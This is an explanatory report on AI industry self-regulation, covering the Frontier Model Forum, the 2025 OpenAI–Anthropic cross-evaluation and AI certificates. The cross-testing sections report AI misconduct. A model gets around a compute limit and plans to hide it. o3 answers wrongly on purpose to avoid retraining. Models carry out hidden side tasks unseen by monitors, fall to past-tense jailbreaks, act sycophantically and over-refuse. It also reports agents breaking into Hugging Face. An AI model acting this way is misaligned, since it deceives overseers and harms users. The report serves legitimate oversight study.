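In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require certification by outside auditors. By then government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Yosie, speaking for the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. King later took some credit for the reform. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he cited a federal report stating that his research with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise".

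Accredited auditors now visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Audits counted toward certification from 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007. The certificate lasts three years. It covers the company's management system and sets no limit on emissions.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members and non-members after certification began, again allowing for companies' choice to join. On average, certification had no detectable effect. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado had found signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010. Certification may have needed time to work, or output may have changed differently in the two groups during those years of recession and recovery.

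Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. In their 2014 draft, they found that membership itself no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the early gains had run out, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

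The association's own figures compare members only with their own past, so they do not establish whether the code reduces emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that auditors examine nearly 1,200 plants and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since the same year. Independent researchers could compare members with non-members because federal law requires both to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI has no comparable public register, and probably too few companies for a statistical comparison.

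## The Frontier Model Forum and why members seldom criticise one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of six leading AI developers. Its members share information about dangerous model behaviour and attacks, and they publish joint guidance. There is no public record of the Forum grading, censuring or expelling any of them. Members also say little in public about each other's safety practice, and they have commercial reasons for this. In 2025 and 2026, they usually directed their public criticism at companies outside the Forum. Most public grading comes from non-profits. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these exercises, and its best overall grade was a C+.

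### Six members and a small budget

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Like the nuclear utilities, they organised themselves while stricter rules looked likely. CNN reported that American and European lawmakers were expected to push for binding AI legislation that autumn. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee that June, lists the same six members. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

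The members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum does not lobby. In the founding announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the companies promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance does not mention one.

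The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, compared with INPO's $99 million. The Forum's board also has less authority than INPO's. Four of its six directors worked in policy or public affairs, and none was a chief executive. The directors can agree on guidance, but they probably could not promise that their companies would delay a launch.

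To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership*, a 2024 version of the conditions, also requires it to acknowledge publicly that these models carry risks, to publish its guidelines for managing them, and to show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluation and commit to at least three years of funding for the Forum's safety work. These conditions are stricter than the early chemical code in one respect, because applicants must supply evidence before they join. But they do not specify who checks that a member still meets them a few years later, or what happens if it does not.

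### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. A common example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent.
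- Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If engineers at one member company find a prompt that gets their model to give dangerous advice about a virus, they can share it in confidence with the other members, whose engineers can try it on their own models, block it and add it to their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses for what a member learns this way, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. A member may not use a rival's disclosure to make its own product more competitive. Public criticism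 of the rival is not on the list either, so members learn more about each other's weaknesses but are less free to talk about what they learn.

Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum says this has led to real improvements, but it gives no figures and describes no specific fix, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference the exchange has made. The Forum plans to let other frontier developers take part without joining.

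The members' best-known exchange of information concerns a common adversary. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, which is training a new model on a more capable model's answers without permission. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, American officials estimated that this cost the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. All three companies have something to gain from stopping it, and they can work together on it without admitting a fault.

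The agreement covers models and the people who attack them, but leaves out most of what a company does. An INPO inspector would want to know if a member had skipped a test, overruled its safety staff or launched a model before the review was finished, but such lapses would not obviously fit any of the agreement's three categories.

### No public record of a sanction

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk thresholds and the security of AI agents. None appears from its title to assess a member. Every company that had ever joined was still a member in June 2026, so the Forum had not expelled anyone. It may have reprimanded members privately, but it has not announced any reprimands, and its membership conditions contain no procedure for issuing them.

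The Forum now rates jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a framework that combines scores for how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The rating applies to the technique, regardless of which company's model it defeats. The Forum is inviting comments on the first version until 21 December 2026.

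The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. The Forum's conditions require safety reviews that can delay a release, but not a promise to pause, so all four may still have complied. The Forum has not published a ruling on whether they did.

### Reasons to keep quiet

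Companies do not disclose the criticisms they decide not to make, so their reasons for staying silent are hard to determine. Several motives are plausible, and some have better evidence than others.

One explanation for why members seldom criticise one another is fear of retaliation. Developers hire each other's former employees and, since March 2025, have received information about some of each other's vulnerabilities, so a rival may know about faults that the public does not. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly responded, calling the advertisements dishonest and accusing Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI. This is only weak evidence of how a company would respond to criticism of its safety practices,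 since the quarrel was over advertising and Altman did not reveal any hidden failing.

A company that criticises another can also damage the whole industry's standing, including its own. The Bhopal disaster damaged the standing of chemical companies in general, and something similar may have happened in AI in June 2026, when the American government restricted an Anthropic model after a warning from Amazon. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest model.

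Even if a member's criticism of another developer works, most of the benefit goes to others. Customers who leave the unsafe developer spread among all its competitors, and the public gets safer products without paying the critic. The campaign against distillation avoided this problem because each company stood to recover its own lost sales.

Developers often know too little about their rivals' internal practices to make a serious accusation. They can test a competitor's released model like any other customer, but they rarely see its internal records. This also makes retaliation less of a threat, because a criticised company would know little it could use against its critic. Developers learn something about each other through departing staff and shared vulnerabilities, but that knowledge is probably incomplete.

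Members also depend on one another financially. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has had a similar relationship with OpenAI. If Amazon publicly attacked Anthropic's safety record, it would lower the value of its own shares and risk a large cloud contract.

Finally, people may dismiss a competitor's criticism as marketing. When Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised xAI in 2025, he first said that he had been reluctant to do so because he worked for a competitor, and that his criticism was not about competition.

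Lawyers add to the caution. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on it.

### What a critic stands to gain or lose

An invented example shows how the motives combine. Developer A has found a serious fault in the safeguards of a rival, B. If A publishes the finding, it will gain 4 units of profit from customers who leave B, but lose 3 because the news will make people trust AI companies less in general. There is also a 60% chance that B will retaliate by exposing one of A's faults, which would cost A 5. The expected cost of retaliation is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so A's expected change in profit is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. A stays silent even if publication would be worth 20 to the public, because A receives none of that benefit.

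If A were sure that B would not retaliate, its net result would be +1 and it would publish. With a 20% chance of retaliation, it would break even. But the +1 is small enough that a modest change could erase it. If half the customers who would have left B dismissed the criticism as marketing, while general distrust stayed the same, A's gain would fall from 4 to 2, and it would lose 1 by publishing even if B did nothing.

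The result changes again if B is an outsider with a poor reputation. People may not blame A for B's faults, so the harm to A from distrust might fall from 3 to, say, 1. B may also know less about A, which could cut the chance of retaliation to 20% and the expected harm from it to 1.

| Invented case | Customers gained | Cost of distrust | Expected cost of retaliation | Result for A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
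| A criticises a fellow member | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| The same, without retaliation | 4 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| The same, but half the customers dismiss it as marketing | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| A criticises an outsider | 4 | 1 | 1 | +2 |

If real companies reason like this, they should mostly criticise outsiders, and for things that anyone can verify. They should also sometimes prefer to complain privately to the government, because this causes less public distrust and the rival may not be able to trace the complaint.

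The example assumes that A's criticism is correct. If A were wrong, the public would gain nothing, and the threat of retaliation would be useful because it discourages careless accusations.

### The criticism of xAI

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Just before the launch, its Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Barak wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but said they at least did something to test their models before release and document the results.

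The episode fits the example fairly well. xAI was outside the Forum, and anyone could see that the report was missing. But the critics were individuals posting under their own names, whereas the example describes a company. An employee who speaks out wins no customers and may simply be angry or worried. If the rival retaliates, much of the harm falls on the employer, which can say that the employee was not speaking for the company.

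xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. The two researchers may have helped to bring this about, but xAI was also under pressure from the scandal over the antisemitic messages and from new European rules. In any case the improvement did not go far. The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's overall grade from D at the end of 2025 to F in July 2026. Its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that tied dangerous test results to decisions about release.

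### What companies said about rivals in 2026

Companies were willing to criticise DeepSeek officially. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese developer was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work through distillation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum published warnings about distillation the same month. Distillation raises a safety concern because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. But the companies were also protecting their profits, and DeepSeek was a foreign competitor with little political support in Washington. The criticism does not seem to have stopped the copying, which Meserole still described as a serious threat in June.

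Amazon's part in the withdrawal of an Anthropic model fits the example less well, because both companies belong to the Forum and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* bases its account on American news reports. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a very capable model with safeguards meant to make it fit for public use. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a series of prompts that made it provide restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon raised this with senior officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was narrow and that the safeguards as a whole still held. Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before the Commerce Department imposed export controls. It lifted them on 30 June, about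 two and a half weeks later.

No public criticism of a rival in this period had such a large effect, yet Amazon did not criticise Anthropic publicly. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic did not keep it silent, at least after officials asked. The government could act on a single report in a way that customers and commentators could not.

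The Forum's agreement covers findings such as jailbreaks, and both companies had signed it. But it gives nobody the power to withdraw a model, or to decide who is right when the company that finds a jailbreak thinks it is serious and the model's developer does not. The Forum's new rating framework could help with such a dispute, because it scores how much a jailbreak unlocks and how widely it works. Executives at both Amazon and Anthropic have endorsed the framework.

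Developers have also examined a rival's work by mutual consent, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025.

### Grades from outside

The Forum does not publish grades for its members, so the public has to rely on small non-profits and individual researchers. SaferAI, a French non-profit, ranks companies' published safety policies. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, compared companies' safety work more broadly, but its last major update was in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year, and the summer 2026 edition covers nine companies.

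The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew. They included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Oxford paper on lessons from nuclear power and aviation. Each expert could choose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

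| Company | Forum member | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | No | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | No |

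The four Forum members in the Index took the top four places, so the Forum shows no sign of the adverse selection that researchers looked for in the chemical industry, where the worst performers might be the most likely to join. This does not show that membership made them safer, because the Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, and publication raises a company's score in the Index. Forum members are also among the richest developers and can afford larger safety teams. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which are also members.

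All nine companies did badly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. This area counts for a sixth of the overall score. Anthropic's grades in the other five areas average roughly a B−. A company that thinks existential risk is remote could fairly object that a sixth is too much, though someone who thinks it is the most important risk could object that it is too little.

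Mistral did object to the Index, saying that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to AFP's report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and one of the indicators is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is much harder once customers have the model on their own computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety policy or set up a whistleblowing channel. Z.ai also releases open models, and it finished four places higher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting a response.

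The institute is not neutral either. It campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, and two of its 37 indicators concern its own activities. One is whether a company answered its survey. The other is whether the company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These two indicators can have only a small effect on the overall grade, and the outside experts decide how much they count.

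A more serious limitation is that the experts work almost entirely from what companies choose to disclose. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It often cannot tell whether a company is careless or merely secretive, and it does not try to grade some important matters, such as spending to protect models from theft. INPO, by contrast, had close access but kept its grades secret.

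It is also unclear whether low grades change much. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ after it published a more detailed safety framework, but it might have published one anyway, because several companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

### The Forum's case for not judging members

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share dangerous findings only if they feel safe doing so. In its May 2026 brief, it says that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. For example, a developer might notice that one of its models had come close to evading a control without causing harm. Other developers would benefit from knowing, but if telling them led to a lower grade or a government investigation, the company's lawyers would probably advise against it. The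 other developers might then discover the same weakness through an incident of their own.

This argument is strong when a body depends on voluntary disclosures. INPO could combine confidential discussions with grades because its inspectors also visited the plants and could find problems that nobody had volunteered. The Forum does not inspect its members, so if they stopped disclosing problems, it would have little to grade them on.

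The argument still leaves room for others to judge the companies. The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. It asks only that sharing a finding not trigger a duty to report by itself. By the same reasoning, a separate body could inspect and grade developers without using anything they had told the Forum in confidence.

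According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the Forum's founders are working on an organisation for AI safety standards, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would not necessarily grade them.

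## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, the first such exchange between rival AI developers. Each company reported faults in the other's models, but also found that they did better than its own on some tests. The exercise covered only models that were already on sale, and neither company examined how the other decides what to release. In 2026 the two companies negotiated a binding agreement to test each other's models, but neither has announced signing one.

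### How the exercise worked

The companies agreed in early summer to examine each other's public models with tests they had built for their own. Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Both companies used the public API, the programming interface available to any paying developer, so they tested the models without the extra instructions and filters in products such as ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters on its API, because these would have blocked test questions before the model could respond.

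The two companies had no common standard. Each chose its own tests and changed them as little as possible for the other's models. They then exchanged results to reduce the risk of a serious misunderstanding, and published separate reports on 27 August 2025.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both have since released several newer generations of models, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence of what rivals can learn by testing each other's models.

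### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied mostly on an automated auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers gave it about 250 seed prompts, short instructions that each described a situation to explore. The agent played the user and made up any files or messages the situation required.

In one case the agent posed as a partner in a wealth management firm that was about to push its clients into risky investments to earn higher fees. GPT-4.1 went along with the plan and recommended that a cautious 68-year-old widow put 55% of her portfolio into shares and similar assets, including cryptocurrency and funds that triple the market's gains and losses. The researchers had meant to test whether a model would try to protect its existing goals, but the agent did not carry out the scenario as planned and found this fault instead.

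Each model's scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them, and researchers read some of them themselves. Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of seed prompts. Clear differences between models are more informative.

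On most measures, o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when a simulated user wanted help with something dangerous. If their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed advice on making drugs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a single direct request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as careful as o3. In these extreme scenarios, o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

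Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with users too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed to be having delusions. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

Another test measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to test software that handicapped OpenAI's models. They were not acutely worried about sabotage by any model they tested.

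Some findings depended on the testing tool. Anthropic also ran a second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, which chose what to investigate and examined each model 50 times. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude in four areas. The first was the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's standing instructions above a user's requests. In one test the instructions contained a secret password, and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3, when users spent several turns trying to talk them out of their instructions. But OpenAI had developed those conversations against its own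 models, so the test may have missed weaknesses in Claude.

To test jailbreaking, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude was most vulnerable to questions in the past tense, so a model that would refuse to explain how to do something harmful might explain how people used to do it. The Claude models scored a little lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and disabled people. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained what the Fair Housing Act requires, but the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak.

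The third area was hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were often no help. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions and got more right and more wrong. On one set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. As a hypothetical example, if two models are right half the time when they answer, one that answers 30 questions out of 100 makes 15 mistakes and one that answers 90 makes 45. iAfrica reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance was probably somewhere between the two approaches.

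OpenAI's last set of tests looked for scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid a penalty. It used 13 simulated assignments, designed with the outside evaluator Apollo Research, and ran each one 100 times. An average rate doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few tasks. A model that cheats in 60 runs of one task and never in the other 12 averages 4.6%, close to the 5% average of a model that cheats in five runs of every task. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks in which each model cheated rarely or never. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, Opus 4 and o4-mini had higher rates, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

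### Technical and diplomatic limits

Several of the limits were technical. Anthropic's main test software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made obvious errors using its tools in about 6% of conversations. The software also discarded the reasoning models' private reasoning between turns and could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. More engineering time would probably have fixed most of these problems. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, but news reports made them. Mint wrote in September 2026 that the exercise had reportedly found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers, which is hard to reconcile with the near-tie in OpenAI's scheming tests.

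Anthropic's use of Claude as the judge is an obvious worry, since a model may rate answers like its own more highly. Hiding the models' names only partly helps, because a model's style can identify it. Even so, o3 scored as well as Claude or better under the Claude judge. The clearer case of bias was in OpenAI's jailbreak test, where the grader made mistakes on every model but more often on Claude. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and publishing this, but a grader that belonged to neither company would have been better.

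Anthropic lacked access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, at least partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and quoted a run in which Opus 4 got around a limit on computing power and then planned an explanation that would avoid admitting it. Anthropic had to leave out any test that needed the same kind of text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI had such text and quoted some of o3's reasoning in its own report, including a passage in which o3 decided to answer some questions wrongly to avoid being retrained. It evidently did not share this kind of text with Anthropic, probably because a competitor could use it to train a model. Anthropic therefore based its good opinion of o3 on the model's behavior, without seeing its reasoning.

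There was no technical need to restrict the testing to released models either. In 2024 OpenAI gave American and British government testers access to its o1 model before release, and they shared their findings with the company before the launch, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Unlike Anthropic, though, those testers did not sell a competing chatbot. The models Anthropic tested had already been in public use for some time. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, about a month after Anthropic finished testing. If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 and found a serious fault, OpenAI could have delayed the launch.

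Unlike INPO's inspectors, who examined how nuclear plants were run, neither company examined how the other was run, and API access would not have let them. Anthropic could not tell how dangerous GPT-4.1 was in practice, because OpenAI may have had other safeguards that would have caught the requests Anthropic tested.

A bad result carried no penalty, and it is hard to show that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI replied that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which must have been nearly finished when the tests took place. Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was much better at resisting misuse and somewhat less sycophantic, but did not say how much of this was due to OpenAI's tests. The exercise more plausibly improved the tests themselves. Bowman and colleagues say that working on OpenAI's models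 helped them improve their methods, and OpenAI reexamined some of its tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two competitors, published criticism of each other by name, which Forum members seldom do. Agreeing to the exercise in advance probably made this easier, since both companies faced criticism and neither could call the other's report an attack.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude on 29 July 2025, a few weeks after finishing its own tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* takes the date from Wired, which broke the story on 1 August. The two companies still published their test results almost four weeks later.

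OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, according to The American Bazaar. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports Anthropic's complaint that OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product. OpenAI said its use of Claude was standard practice in the industry and called Anthropic's decision to block its access disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

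Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke the terms, because the public accounts rely on unnamed sources and the two companies' statements. Nothing in those accounts suggests that Anthropic was punishing OpenAI for its test results, and the exception for safety work also counts in Anthropic's favour.

But that exception is hard to apply. When OpenAI's engineers measure how well Claude resists jailbreaks, they are doing a safety evaluation but may also learn how to make GPT-5 a stronger competitor. In 2025 Anthropic alone decided which uses were acceptable, and it could enforce its decision immediately. A nuclear utility that shut out INPO would have had to explain itself to its insurer, but an AI company can shut out a rival's testers just by citing its terms of service. Testers who know they can be shut out this easily may hesitate to publish a damaging result, particularly if their colleagues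 use the rival's products every day.

### The talks in 2026

Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's researchers, hoped the exercise would become a regular practice, iAfrica reported. But in their report, he, Bowman and their colleagues wrote that they expected such joint efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising, whereas every developer and outside evaluator can use tests that a company publishes. There is no public sign of a second round.

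On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had negotiated a legally binding agreement. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Lawyers for both companies had worked on the text earlier in the year, and both companies declined to comment, the Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*.

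Accounts differ on whether the talks continued. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes them as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but this claim comes from a podcast's summary of the news. The Information's source did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Neither company had announced a signed agreement by December 2026, so the deal is best treated as unsigned.

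Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), published a week later, relays his statement from Bloomberg. Working together could mean mutual testing, but it could equally mean meetings or shared research.

A binding contract could stop either company from ending the tests at will, depending on its cancellation terms. The promise not to keep data would make it harder for a tester to train its models on the rival's answers. It might also make findings harder to check, if the tester had to delete the conversations that supported them. None of the reported terms required either company to publish its findings or act on them.

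The exclusion of unreleased models looks more serious after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SBS reports that the agents were unreleased, so a testing agreement on these terms would not have covered them.

In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed a broader arrangement in which rival companies would review each other's frontier models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he suggested including xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. He conceded that his competitors had not agreed (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*).

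Liability is one of at least two reasons for lawyers to be wary of such schemes. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous, and the company releases it anyway, anyone harmed can use the warning in court. Musk said the liability would be enormous. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that doesn't take part avoids creating such evidence. That is a real obstacle, but the threat of liability would also give a rival's findings some force, which the 2025 results lacked.

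The other reason is competition law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has worried that cooperation among the leading companies could violate it. On 20 September 2026, paying subscribers brought a class action after Amodei called for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development and Altman and Musk expressed sympathy. The suit concerned the pace of development, and safety tests would be easier to defend, but it probably made lawyers more cautious about any agreement between the same companies.

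It is also unclear how much a rival with only API access can add. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, ranked current models by how often they cheated to get a high score on a task. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It could publish the kind of ranking that OpenAI and Anthropic avoided in 2025.

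A rival's engineers would probably be most useful reviewing material that ordinary customers never see, such as unreleased models, private reasoning and training data. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give outsiders access to some of this, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists four independent assessors and no competing developer.

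## Certificates AI companies can buy

A developer that does not want a rival examining its systems can pay a certifier to do it. ISO/IEC 42001, the older of the two main schemes covered here, certifies how a company manages its AI work, and several frontier developers hold the certificate. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, tests individual AI agents, and its best-known holders are companies that sell AI tools to businesses. Neither certificate means that a frontier model is safe. In both schemes the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and an experiment with factories in India suggests that this makes audits much less reliable. False passes fell by 80% when the factories could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors and a second team re-checked some of the readings.

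### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Private certifiers inspect companies for compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, not the two international bodies that published the standard in December 2023. Its main requirements, according to an August 2026 summary by the think tank CEPA, are that a company assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The certificate covers this management system, not a model or a product, as the compliance vendor Nexurion notes in its guide *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023*.

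The company first chooses what the certificate will cover. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* says that some companies include all their AI services at once and others begin with a few. Only some include the AI that their own staff use. Leaving it out is a serious gap at a frontier developer, because its strongest models may be in use inside the company before customers have access to them.

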